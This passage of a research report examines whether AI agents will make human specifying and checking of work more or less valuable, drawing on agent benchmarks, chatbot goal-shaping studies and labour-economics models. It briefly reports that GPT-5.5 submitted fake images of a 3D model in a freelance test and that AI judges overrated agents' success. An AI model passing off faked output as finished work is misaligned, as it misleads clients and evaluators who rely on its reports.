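Better models will probably search better, and an agent can read every document a company has, which no analyst has time to do. Companies can also write more down, for instance by transcribing meetings. But no record can contain a decision that nobody has made. If the coffee company has never considered whether a ski hotel counts as lost in summer, neither an agent nor an analyst can find the answer in its records.

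### Clients who don't know what they want

People often learn what they want by seeing something they don't want. Designers and consultants have long used sketches and questions to help clients work out what they want, and AI systems can now produce both at very little cost. An agent could write one version of the coffee company's report for each definition of a lost customer and let the manager react to them.

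Some evidence suggests that drafts have this effect. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, examined 30 requirements that people had added to a task during conversations with a chatbot. In 60% of cases, the chatbot had produced something, such as a draft, that led the person to ask for a change or addition. In another 10%, it had steered the conversation, for example by suggesting next steps.

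In these cases a person still stated the requirement, but that person was the client. At the coffee company, that would be the manager, who may no longer need an analyst to turn business questions into data questions. People could therefore keep doing the translating even if the professionals who do it for a living lose that work.

Drafts help only when the client can see what is wrong with them. An analyst who knows the business might object to a figure that the manager would accept.

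Asking the user questions has a similar limit. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that a question is useful only if its answer affects the result and the user can provide it. The coffee company's manager can say whether small offices matter, but may not know whether the analysis should identify customers by account number or delivery address.

### What agents do when something is missing

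An agent has to notice that it needs to ask a question before it can ask a good one. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do, deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions, and let the agents question a simulated user. They kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve, so in one set of 100, Opus 4.5 had solved every task in at least one of three attempts with full instructions. With information missing and nobody to ask, it solved 47%. When it could ask, it solved 78%, recovering a little over half the loss.

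The size of the loss depended on what the instructions left out. When they left out background, such as which team "the team" meant, Opus solved 92% of the tasks without help, though there were only about a dozen such tasks. When they left out a rule or a threshold, it solved 37% without help and about 78% with the user's help. One of Pu and colleagues' examples is a request for the "top customers" with no definition of "top", and "lost customers" has the same gap.

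Models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. In this set, GPT-5.2 asked at least one in 97% of its attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. In a set of programming tasks, the figures were 81% and 0%. GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking in both sets, but an AI judge found its questioning excessive in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything.

Instructions about the user's availability also affected the results. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts and completed 65% of the scored steps. When they told it the user was a busy executive who should rarely be disturbed, it asked 124 questions and completed 56%. A manager who tells a model not to interrupt may therefore get worse work without knowing why.

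Huang and colleagues tested newer models but did not answer the models' questions. They counted a run as successful if the agent finished the task and respected every limit. Success fell from 76.5% with complete instructions to 25% with a vague goal and 12.5% with a missing one. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate was 36.6% with a missing goal, higher than the 31.6% with a vague one.

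Agents may detect a missing goal more easily than one with two meanings. Pu and colleagues saw something similar with Gemini 3 Flash, which often made a confident wrong guess about a vague phrase such as "the file". Deleting the phrase could make the gap easier to recognise. The coffee company faces the harder case, because its manager will say "lost customers" rather than leave the goal out.

Agents had even more trouble with missing limits. The same estimate raised their success rate only from 0% to 3.2%, because they seldom asked what they were not allowed to do.

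Models that were good at carrying out complete instructions were not reliably good at handling incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the most successful of the five models when instructions were complete, but ranked fourth and fifth on average when something was vague or missing. How often agents asked questions varied more with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, than with the model. With one harness, agents asked something in 27% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 9% to 11% for the other three. Developers could therefore probably get agents to ask more questions without waiting for a better model.

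Both teams removed part of a complete task, so a right answer always existed, and Pu and colleagues' simulated user could look it up. The teams therefore measured whether an agent can recover a translation that a person has already made. But the coffee company's manager may never have decided what "lost" means, so the most useful question would be one that prompts a decision. An agent would get no credit for asking it in either test.

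### How much AI systems already shape the goal

Kewenig and colleagues took their estimate of the AI's share of goal-shaping, 11% to 26%, from Kim and colleagues' analysis of 638 publicly available chatbot conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning.

An AI model analysed each conversation in four steps. It identified what the user wanted to produce and split every message into small actions, which it labelled as shaping the goal, execution or something else. It then listed the requirements, meaning the smallest conditions that someone could check separately, such as a rest stop after lunch in a plan for a day in New York. Next, it judged how strongly each action had influenced each requirement. Finally, it added up the influence:

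M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

Here I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r. The sum covers every action that speaker p (the person or the AI) took in role ρ, such as shaping or execution.

Suppose the coffee company's manager says that offices that stop ordering should count as lost, and the model gives this statement an influence score of 1. (The scores here are invented.) If the manager said it because the chatbot had asked whether only closed accounts mattered, the question might score 0.5, and the chatbot would get a third of the credit for shaping this requirement. But if the manager thought of it while reading the chatbot's draft, the method would count the draft as execution and give the manager all the credit for shaping. The method may therefore understate how much AI systems affect goals, since drafts prompt so many of people's requirements.

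By this measure, people did 75% to 89% of the shaping, depending on the kind of task. Chatbots rarely set the overall aim but contributed much more to the detailed requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Even when people choose the direction, an AI system that fills in the details can change the decision. For example, the definition of a lost customer determines whether the coffee company buys a van.

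Agents appeared to shape goals less than chatbots did, but an agent may make choices, such as which database column to count, without stating them as requirements. In data analysis, agents running on older models introduced about 6% of the requirements, compared with 47% for chatbots. Kim and colleagues also ran simulations that differed only in whether the AI had to send a message before using a tool. Requiring the message raised the AI's share of the requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%.

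People can also leave more of the goal to the AI by giving vaguer instructions. In another simulation, the AI introduced 31% of the requirements when a simulated user behaved normally and 70% when the user gave only vague directions. The number of requirements had almost no correlation with the quality of the result. The simulated users were AI models, so real people might have objected to some of the additions.

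Kewenig and colleagues take the 11% to 26% as a sign that users overestimate their own contribution. But no one asked the users in the 638 conversations how much they thought they had contributed. Kim and colleagues asked ten other people, who had each planned a trip with an AI system, before and after showing them an analysis of their conversation. After seeing the analysis, participants lowered their rating of their own part in the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. They raised their rating of their own part in shaping the goal by 0.2 points and lowered the AI's by 0.4.

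So the participants had overestimated how much of the work they did, but on average not how much of the goal they set. Individual ratings of goal-shaping moved in both directions, and some participants were surprised by how many small decisions the AI had made. The result is weak evidence either way, because there were only ten participants and they saw a screen of scores that may have influenced their second answers.

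### Who answers for the result

Even if an AI system could translate a problem perfectly, a company might still want a person to be responsible for the translation. Product managers are a good test of this because they connect business goals and users' needs with what engineers build. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft between April and June 2025 and interviewed 15.

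Most already used AI for some of the writing. Of those who did not manage other people, 73% used it to draft or refine documents. One had used it to turn brainstorming notes into product requirements and to draft statements of the problem and possible solutions. But many hesitated to hand over work they felt highly accountable for, including specifications. One insisted that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors".

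Identity was another reason, besides accountability. Some managers saw writing or strategy as part of who they were, and one who took pride in writing well felt that an AI system's words would no longer be their own craft. These feelings may slow the change, but they aren't evidence that a person would write a better specification. An employer might also care less about them than the managers do. The study covers one company that makes AI products and encourages staff to use them, and the AI tools in the study date from early 2025.

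Another manager had handed the writing of a regular newsletter over to AI. The manager said the AI was "now responsible", "but I am still accountable", because the newsletter went out under the manager's name. The manager answers for the result without doing the work, as a finance director does when signing accounts that others prepared.

A manager can notice a mistake in a newsletter by reading it, but a specification is harder to approve because the mistake may be an omission. One product manager could not trust AI output without a quick way to validate it. For the coffee company, an agent could make validation quick by showing what each definition of a lost customer implies. The manager could then choose between the two definitions in a minute, without having thought of either. Accountability would still require a person to choose, but not to do the analysis that revealed the choice.

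Approval still takes time. In Patwardhan and colleagues' test, experts needed an average of 109 minutes to assess a result and an estimated 404 minutes to do the task themselves. At that rate, one accountable person could approve nearly four pieces of work in the time it takes to produce one. The tasks came with precise instructions, so these figures don't include the time needed to find a flaw in the problem itself. People may also be tempted to approve work without understanding it, as half the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey admitted to doing.

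*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record of who contributed what can serve as evidence but can't determine who is responsible when a judgement shaped by AI causes harm. On a related question, Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review the same student's conversations with a chatbot. Both saw broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one scored the student's work 0 and the other left it at 100.

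If doing the work doesn't determine who is accountable for it, companies and courts have some freedom to decide. They could require the accountable person to define the problem, or only to sign the result. An AI system could therefore do the translating even when a person must answer for the work. Requiring the person who signs to explain which other definitions they considered, and why they rejected them, would better protect the professional's role.

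### Harder jobs, and who defined them

AI systems can now complete much harder jobs from start to finish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, such as architectural designs and animated videos. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to a table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

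People had already defined these projects well. The professional who did the original job supplied the brief and the files, and the researchers asked for anything that was missing. They also excluded projects that required talking to someone, which is how a freelancer usually finds out what a client wants. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% therefore mainly reflects AI systems getting better at carrying out work that people have already defined.

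Completing these projects takes more than execution, though. Mazeika and colleagues found that work could meet every item on a detailed checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked evaluators to judge each piece as a whole. To pass, an agent has to meet some expectations that nobody wrote down, and Fable 5.2 did so on about two projects in five. Many clients share these expectations, and Ide and Talamàs argue that a model can learn such expectations from examples.

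AI systems also did some of the checking in the July tests. A second agent played a demanding client, compared the work with the brief and sent it back for changes. That seems to have improved the results. But the same tests showed that AI judges could not replace human ones, because they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model.

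Work inside an organisation may be harder for AI systems than freelance work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. One reason could be that the models didn't know enough about the organisation, but they could also have made mistakes in carrying out the tasks.

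Mathematics is an example of what AI can do when a problem needs no translating. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of the problems, which included open research questions.

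A mathematical problem of this kind has defined terms and a strict test of success. A proof is correct regardless of what the person who asked for it wanted, and a computer can often check it. A question like "Why are we losing customers?" has neither defined terms nor a strict test. The run is strong evidence that a short prompt can be enough for very difficult work if it refers to a problem that people have already made precise. It doesn't show whether the model could have chosen problems worth solving.

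Anthropic's research poses a bigger problem for the premise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading research usually includes deciding what to try next and what would count as an answer, so some of that 26% is probably translation. But Claude worked under human supervision, and a broad aim such as making a model faster already includes a measure of success. Anthropic's models also supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the problems were already well defined when Claude took them on.

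Some users have begun to let the AI system choose even the aim. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, asked Fable 5.2 to do the most impressive thing it could, and also to start a profitable business and do original academic research. The business request sets a test of success but specifies almost nothing else, so the system has to find a problem that customers would pay to have solved. One person's demonstrations can't establish how often it would find a good one.

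The coffee company could try something more modest, such as giving an agent access to its order records and asking every Monday what needs attention. The company already has the numbers, so the agent might identify a fall in new sign-ups as the real problem. If AI systems become good at this, they will choose problems as well as solve them, which would change what a professional's judgement is worth to an employer.

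## When specifying would command higher pay: the economic models

Even if AI systems never learn to do problem translation and every project depends on it, employers will pay well for it only if people who do it well are hard to find. The coffee company, for example, can't deliver anything until somebody unlocks the warehouse, but it pays very little for this because almost anyone can turn a key.

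Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, gives a simple formula that helps here. Output depends on computing power and on bottlenecks, which are tasks that still need people. An extra worker at a bottleneck adds

w = α·Y / l

where Y is total output, l is the number of people doing the bottleneck task and α is the weight of that task in production. In a competitive market, w is also roughly what the worker earns. With invented numbers, if α is 0.2, output is 1,000 and 10 people do the task, each adds 20. If cheaper computing doubles output and nobody else can do the task, each adds 40. But if output doubles while the number of people doing the task rises to 40, each adds only 10. The task is still a bottleneck, and the people who do it earn half as much as before.

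Autor asks in his slides whether bottlenecks should be equated with rising scarcity, but he leaves the question open. He also writes that if computers can do every task, an extra worker is worth only the computing power they save, and this amount stays the same however large the economy grows.

### Finding the next improvement

The best theoretical support for the strong claim comes from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. (Steve Jobs used to call the computer a bicycle for the mind.) In their basic model, a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round, the worker spots something worth improving with probability γ, and making the improvement is worth M after subtracting the effort it takes. The work ends the first time the worker spots nothing. The expected value of the whole process is therefore

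V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM / (1 − γ)

An analyst with a γ of 0.5 finds one improvement per project on average, and an analyst with a γ of 0.8 finds four. If each improvement is worth 10, their work is worth an average of 10 and 40 per project. The table shows how different tools would change that gap.

| | Weaker analyst | Stronger analyst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 10 | 40 | 30 |
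| Tool doubles M | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Tool doubles M and raises the weaker analyst's γ to 0.75 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Tool doubles M and spots half of what each analyst would miss | 60 | 180 | 120 |

When the tool only makes improvements easier to carry out, the stronger analyst gains more because they have more improvements to make. This is a simple case of the strong claim that when AI takes over execution, the ability to see what is worth doing becomes more valuable.

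Agrawal and colleagues assume that γ is the same with and without the tool, so only the first two rows come from their model. The other two illustrate what could happen if AI also helps people spot problems. An agent that reads the order records every Monday might flag a fall in new sign-ups that the weaker analyst would have missed and the stronger one had already noticed. The gap would then be smaller than before anyone had AI. But if the agent finds things that both analysts would miss, the stronger one benefits more, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the average number of improvements from four to nine. The weaker analyst still catches up in relative terms, from a quarter of the other's output to a third.

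So the model doesn't settle whether AI makes good judgement more valuable. That depends on whether AI systems notice the same things as the best people or different things. Tests of AI agents so far provide little evidence on this, because they mostly start from tasks that somebody has already defined.

The paper calls γ *opportunity judgment*, the ability to see that something is worth starting or improving. It distinguishes this from *payoff judgment*, the ability to tell which action is best once the situation is known. In its example of payoff judgment, an AI system helps a doctor with diagnosis, but a better diagnosis is worth little if the doctor doesn't know how to treat the disease.

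Suppose that acting on the right explanation for the coffee company's lost customers earns $100,000, and acting on the wrong one loses $50,000. An AI system raises the chance of getting the right explanation from 60% to 80%, so the expected value of acting on it rises from $40,000 to $70,000. A manager who would know what to do nine times out of ten gains an average of $27,000 from the system, while one who would know three times out of ten gains $9,000.

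That result can reverse because people put in less effort when they have a tool. In the paper's general model, they may cut back so much that they succeed less often than before, though the effort they save still leaves them better off overall. The tool is then worth less to people with good payoff judgment, who lose more when the answers get worse. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that opportunity judgment always complements the tool, but payoff judgment does so only if the success rate doesn't fall. The careless approvals in Wu and colleagues' survey suggest that this exception may be fairly common.

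The two kinds of judgment cover only part of problem translation. Opportunity judgment is close to choosing the right problem, and payoff judgment is close to knowing what the manager could do with the answer. But writing down a cut-off for lost customers, or listing the databases that an agent must not touch, could equally count as implementation, the skill that AI substitutes for in the model. In that case, the model would predict higher pay for people who choose problems well and lower pay for people who are good only at writing specifications.

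### Why inequality might fall first and rise later

Agrawal and colleagues also predict how pay gaps will change as tools improve. For example, one analyst might find an average of 1 improvement per project and, because of slow execution, get a value of 10 from it. Another finds 1.5 and gets 20 from each, so they produce 10 and 30 per project. An early AI tool raises the value of each improvement to 25 for both analysts. They then produce 25 and 37.5, and the gap falls from 20 to 12.5. A much better tool raises the value to 60, so they produce 60 and 90, and the gap grows to 30. The early tool's main effect is to remove the difference in execution. The remaining gap comes from the second analyst's better judgement in finding improvements, and it widens as each improvement becomes more valuable.

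This pattern requires people to differ enough in execution to begin with. If they differ only in judgement, the gap widens from the start. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) also finds that the effect on inequality can change sign. In its model, people use a technology for a task only when it does the task better than they can. One possible reason for the change is that a mediocre tool helps only the people who are worse than it, while an excellent one helps everybody, and the remaining differences between them are in what it can't do.

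Agrawal and colleagues use their model to explain why computers increased inequality while early studies of AI mostly found the opposite, with the largest gains going to less experienced call-centre staff and programmers. They suggest that these studies covered only the first phase of AI's effects. That may be right, but the explanation is convenient because the model fits both falling inequality now and rising inequality later. To test it, researchers would have to measure execution and judgement separately.

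The paper finds only one study that comes close, an experiment by Roldán-Monés (2024) in a university debating competition. An AI tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer, and helped stronger debaters with credibility, rhetoric and refuting the other side. If clarity is execution and the rest is judgement, the result fits the model well. But a chatbot can also write a refutation, and stronger debaters had less room to improve their clarity.

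V also differs from pay. Agrawal and colleagues assume that wages reflect what a worker produces, but an employer will pay an analyst 80 for producing 80 only if it can't hire someone equally good for less. Pay therefore depends as much on how many people could do the job as on how valuable the job is.

### Whether AI takes the easy tasks or the hard ones

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson model who can do a job. They assume that tasks can be ranked by difficulty and that a person who can do one task can also do every easier one. Each job combines tasks of different difficulty, and the worker must do all those that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can take the job.

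An analyst's job might have three tasks, rated by the skill they require on an invented scale from 0 to 10: collecting the records (2), defining the measure (5) and building the statistical model (8). If 100 applicants are spread evenly along the scale, 20 of them can do the job. If AI takes over collecting the records, the same 20 qualify and each gets more done, so their pay should rise. If AI also takes over building the model, 50 people qualify, and competition among them should push pay down.

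If defining the measure is instead an 8 and the statistics are a 5, there will still be only 20 people who can do the job after AI takes over the statistics. The same automation then has the opposite effect on pay.

Autor and Thompson's main example is the two kinds of clerk described at the start of this report. Accounting clerks lost mostly easy tasks and became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks lost mostly hard ones and became more numerous and worse paid.

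A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson studied 303. They rated the expertise of thousands of tasks using the words in each task's description rather than anyone's opinion. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary writing and belongs to a predictable field when it does occur. In 2018, occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid about 36% more, up from 18% in 1980. Among occupations with similar proportions of college graduates, the difference was about 19% in 2018 and 15% in 1980.

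Autor and Thompson then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see what each occupation had lost and gained. Proofreaders no longer place the proof and the original side by side on a reading board, an easy task whose removal raised the average expertise of the job. Dispatchers no longer reroute telegraph circuits, a task that took expertise. Across the 303 occupations, pay tended to fall relative to other jobs when an occupation lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and to rise when the reverse happened. Employment moved in the opposite direction to pay.

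These results make it plausible that AI could raise the pay of people who specify work, but the word-based measure is poor at scoring the expertise in this kind of work. Among managers, the occupations that scored as more expert paid slightly less. Autor and Thompson think this is because official descriptions of managers' tasks are broad and vague, with phrases such as "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency". Problem translation is hard to score for the same reason. The task "find out what the manager wants to know" contains no rare words, even though it may be the hardest thing an analyst does.

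It is also unclear why the number of accounting clerks fell. *Expertise* attributes the fall to a smaller supply of qualified people. But someone who could do the whole job is still qualified after a machine takes over the easy half, so the supply should shrink only if employers also add harder tasks or if some clerks had been doing only the easy ones. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that productivity may instead have risen faster than demand for the work. Which explanation is right matters for analysts. If one analyst with AI can answer all the coffee company's questions, the company will need fewer analysts even though problem translation has become no scarcer.

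In the model, any increase in pay may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson assume that automation moves from easier tasks to harder ones. The most skilled workers benefit as machines take over the easier tasks, until the machines can do the hardest task in their own job. Anyone can then do what remains, and pay falls to the level of unskilled work. If specifying is the hardest task in analysts' jobs, their pay could rise for years before AI systems learn to do it, and they could predict little about their future pay from that rise.

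### When the last human task becomes the bottleneck

Economists use the term "O-ring" for work in which one badly done step can ruin everything else, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job like this by multiplying the qualities of its tasks instead of adding them. A worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks, and when a machine takes one over, the worker can spend more time on the others.

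Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the mathematics. If a worker has h hours, produces quality a per hour and divides the time equally among n tasks, output is (ah/n)ⁿ. When machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output becomes

θᵏ · (ah / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose an analyst has eight hours for four tasks: defining the question, collecting the data, analysing it and writing the report. Each hour adds one unit of quality, so spending two hours on each task gives each a quality of 2. Output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. An agent then takes over the last three tasks at the same quality of 2. The analyst spends all eight hours on the definition, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64. If the agent's quality were only 1.5, output would still be 27. It would fall below 16 only if the agent's quality dropped below about 1.26,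 because the better definition makes up for a fair amount of lost quality in the other tasks.

As the agent improves, a good definition also becomes more valuable. Raising the quality of the definition from 4 to 8 adds 32 to output when the agent is at 2, and 108 when it is at 3. The person who specifies the work could then earn much more, since everything the agent does well is wasted if the question is wrong.

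However, the analyst's definition of a lost customer probably won't be four times as good after eight hours as after two. Much of it may come from one conversation with the manager and an hour of looking at order patterns. If its quality can't go above 3, output in the first example rises to 24 instead of 64, and five of the eight hours add nothing. Extra time is more likely to improve the specification in work such as designing a hospital's records system, where there are many people to consult and many ways to go wrong.

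Demand matters here too. Imas gives the example of a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day and customers still want only ten a day in total, the firm needs one worker. If lower prices lead customers to buy far more, the firm may hire. For analysts, the effect depends on how many more studies companies will want when each one costs a tenth as much.

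Imas also points out that employers have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job. An employer that spends $10 million automating one of twenty tasks must still pay a worker to do the other nineteen, but spending the same amount on the only remaining task saves the worker's entire wage. So in the models' most favourable case for high pay, where professionals' work has narrowed to specifying and specifying has become expensive, companies and AI developers also have the greatest incentive to automate it.

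### Jobs that are hard to take apart

All this assumes that specifying stays with the person who used to do the whole job. It could instead become a separate job, or companies could give it to someone else. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can either help a person with one task or do that task alone and leave the other to the person. In a "weak bundle", the tasks are cheap to separate, so AI does one and the person's job narrows to the other. If demand for the product doesn't grow enough, the person is worse off. In a "strong bundle", separating the tasks costs too much, so the person uses AI to do the whole job better and keeps a share of what customers pay for it.

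In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why a bundle may be strong. First, nobody can tell in advance which tasks will come up. A customer service company in Hangzhou, for example, keeps human agents because a routine call can suddenly turn delicate, and passing it back and forth between AI and a person would cost too much. Second, doing one task makes people better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan more accurately after talking to the patient. Third, when several contributors work together, it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a mistake, and clients and regulators want someone to blame.

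Each of these could make problem translation hard to separate from the rest of an analyst's work. An analyst who has handled the order records knows that ski hotels stop buying in summer, and so writes a better definition. Questions that nobody anticipated come up halfway through a project. If the report is wrong, the manager can't easily tell whether the error is in the definition or the calculation.

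This is awkward for the strong claim, because a job in which people only specify and machines do the rest is what remains after a company has split up the bundle. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the weak bundle is the one that narrows in this way. The specifiers most likely to earn more are those who remain responsible for the whole service, as the programmers of the 1950s did, unlike the systems men.

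The tasks left over from a weak bundle can still pay well, though. Online booking took over most of what travel agents did, and US employment in the occupation is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents plan expensive, personalised trips. According to Garicano, average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Finding out what kind of holiday a client would enjoy is a form of problem translation. But part of the rise may have come from the worst-paid agents leaving, which increases the average even if nobody gets a raise. The higher pay also did little for the majority who lost this kind of work.

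Garicano's other main example is accounting. A well-known 2013 study put the probability that accountants and auditors would be automated at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million of them, with a median salary of $81,680. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks to fall by 6%. Accountants apply tax law to a particular client's situation, which involves some problem translation, but they also sign audits and bear the legal risk. It is hard to say how much of their salary pays for each.

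Princeton's summary of a talk Garicano gave in July 2026 describes the other extreme, jobs based on tasks that are self-contained and easy to verify. Once AI can do such a task, its price collapses unless something like strong demand or regulation protects the job. Parts of problem translation could fit this description. If a company has a standard form for requesting sales forecasts, it is easy to check whether the form has been filled in correctly, and few people would expect to earn much by filling it in.

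*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models why companies combine tasks into jobs. In the model, a job's wage reflects its most expert task, so companies waste money when a highly paid person also does easy work. But when work passes to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what came before. Companies decide which tasks to combine by weighing the wasted wages against this extra work.

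AI can change those boundaries without taking over any tasks, by making background information easier to pass on. If an agent can summarise everything the sales team knows about a client, the company might let a lower-paid employee write the specification, or the senior analyst might take back work that used to go to a junior. Gans finds that keeping a bundle together can save the top job while eliminating the less expert job that included the automated task.

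### The case for paying people to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) disagree with these models about what is scarce. They reply directly to Agrawal and colleagues that AI agents are acquiring the judgement that only people have in the "bicycle" model. They argue that "human verification bandwidth" remains scarce, meaning people's capacity to check what agents have done and take responsibility for it.

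They distinguish the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the first, while the second depends on human time and experience and on how long mistakes take to show. Agents can therefore do more and more work that nobody can afford to check. For the coffee company, counting closed accounts is cheap to automate and to check. Predicting how a discount will affect customer losses over five years is just as cheap to automate, but nobody will know for five years whether the prediction was right. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to rely on many unchecked results anyway, because doing so will be profitable in the short run.

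Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, and each report takes 2 hours to specify and 6 to check, while agents do the rest. The team can finish 5 reports a week. Halving the time spent on specifying would raise that to 5.7, while halving the time spent on checking would raise it to 8. In these conditions, an employer should pay much more for a fast, reliable checker than for a fast specifier.

But specifying and checking are hard to separate. Specifying includes stating what counts as done, and a report that must match the finance department's customer count is easier to check than one that only has to look right. If a better specification reduces checking from 6 hours to 4, the team finishes 6.7 reports, more than it would finish by specifying faster. In Schmalbach's trial, more formal instructions also led agents to supply better evidence of what they had done. So even if checking is the scarce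 input, part of the reward could go to people who write specifications that make checking easier.

Catalini and colleagues also include specifying in people's work. They recommend that companies put human intent at the start, machine execution in the middle and human verification at the end, much like the arrangements that Deloitte and Ono proposed. In their paper, they thank four AI systems for "scalable execution" and say that they themselves provided "intent and verification". The disagreement is about whether specifying or verifying will pay better.

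Agrawal and colleagues partly answer the claim that agents will take over judgement. In their model, a fully automated system has to use judgement that somebody set in advance, so it spots opportunities less often than a person would. Small differences in this rate, γ, add up over many rounds. If a person's γ is 0.8 and the system's is 90% of that, or 0.72, the system finds an average of 2.6 improvements instead of 4. Agrawal and colleagues also conclude that better tools could make full automation less attractive, because the tools make people's judgement more productive too.

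This answer assumes that an automated system can never be better than a person at spotting opportunities. That assumption is reasonable for software that follows fixed rules, but much less so for agents that can read every record a company has and change their plans as they go. If the system's γ rose to 0.9, it would find 9 improvements compared with the person's 4, and the same arithmetic would strongly favour automation.

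The same objection applies to Catalini and colleagues. If AI systems can acquire the judgement to choose a problem, it is not obvious why they could not also acquire the judgement to check an answer. Catalini and colleagues reply that one AI system may miss the same errors as another, so its approval creates false confidence. For now, the freelance tests described earlier support this reply, because the AI judges in them were too generous. But computers can already check many mathematical proofs, and companies have an incentive to make other kinds of checking cheaper.

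Taking responsibility may be harder to automate, because someone has to pay when things go wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect part of the profit to go to those who insure AI systems' results. Insuring them requires money and a reputation more than skill at specifying or checking. An accounting firm or an insurer can provide both but an ordinary employee can't, so much of the profit could go to companies rather than their professionals.

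They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn what they know into data that trains their replacements. People who translate problems are especially vulnerable because their work consists largely of writing down what they know. Once the coffee company's analyst records that a customer counts as lost after a quarter without orders, except for ski hotels in summer, the company can give that rule to every agent it uses from then on. The analyst remains scarce only as long as the company keeps facing new questions that the old rules don't answer.

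## What pay and hiring data show so far

In economic models, specifiers' pay can rise or fall, depending largely on how scarce their skill is. Researchers can use payroll records, freelance contracts and job advertisements to see what employers have done so far. But no employer records problem translation separately, so researchers have to measure it indirectly, and some of their data end before agents were widely used.

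### Putting a price on a task

Employers don't pay separately for writing a specification, because it is only one part of a job. Economists can still estimate what the task is worth by comparing people whose jobs include it with people whose jobs don't. In simplified form, they fit the equation

w = a + p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + … + controls

where w is a worker's pay, each T is 1 if the job includes that task and 0 if it doesn't, and each p is the estimated price of the task. The controls account for other differences between workers, such as age and employer.

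Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people of the same age work for the same company. The first monitors servers and earns $80,000. The second also writes specifications and earns $92,000. The third does both and also diagnoses faults, and earns $89,000. The regression would price writing specifications at $12,000 and diagnosing faults at −$3,000. The negative price only means that jobs with fault diagnosis pay less than otherwise similar jobs without it. If the second person's pay advantage over the first later shrinks to $8,000, the price of writing specifications has fallen by a third, even though the task still pays well.

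Richardson and Wang (2026) used this method in *Unbundling jobs*, a study by the payroll company ADP and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They started with records of more than 9 million workers but analyzed only about 7,000, all in selected IT jobs, between 2019 and 2025. They took each job's tasks from its advertisement, sorted them into 25 activities from the O\*NET catalogue, and controlled for age, gender, year and company.

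| Task | Pay in jobs that include it | Price in 2023–2025 compared with 2019–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop technical specifications | Higher | No fall reported |
| Advise others on the design or use of technologies | Higher | No fall reported |
| Develop models of systems, processes or products | Higher | Fell |
| Explain technical details of products or services | Higher | Fell |
| Document technical designs, procedures or activities | On neither list | Fell |
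| Diagnose system or equipment problems | Lower | Fell |
| Monitor the operation of computers | Lower | No fall reported |

The first two rows fit the idea that employers pay well for specifying. But these premiums cover the whole period, most of it before AI agents existed, and Richardson and Wang report which prices fell but not which rose. Their results therefore don't show that AI has made specifying more valuable.

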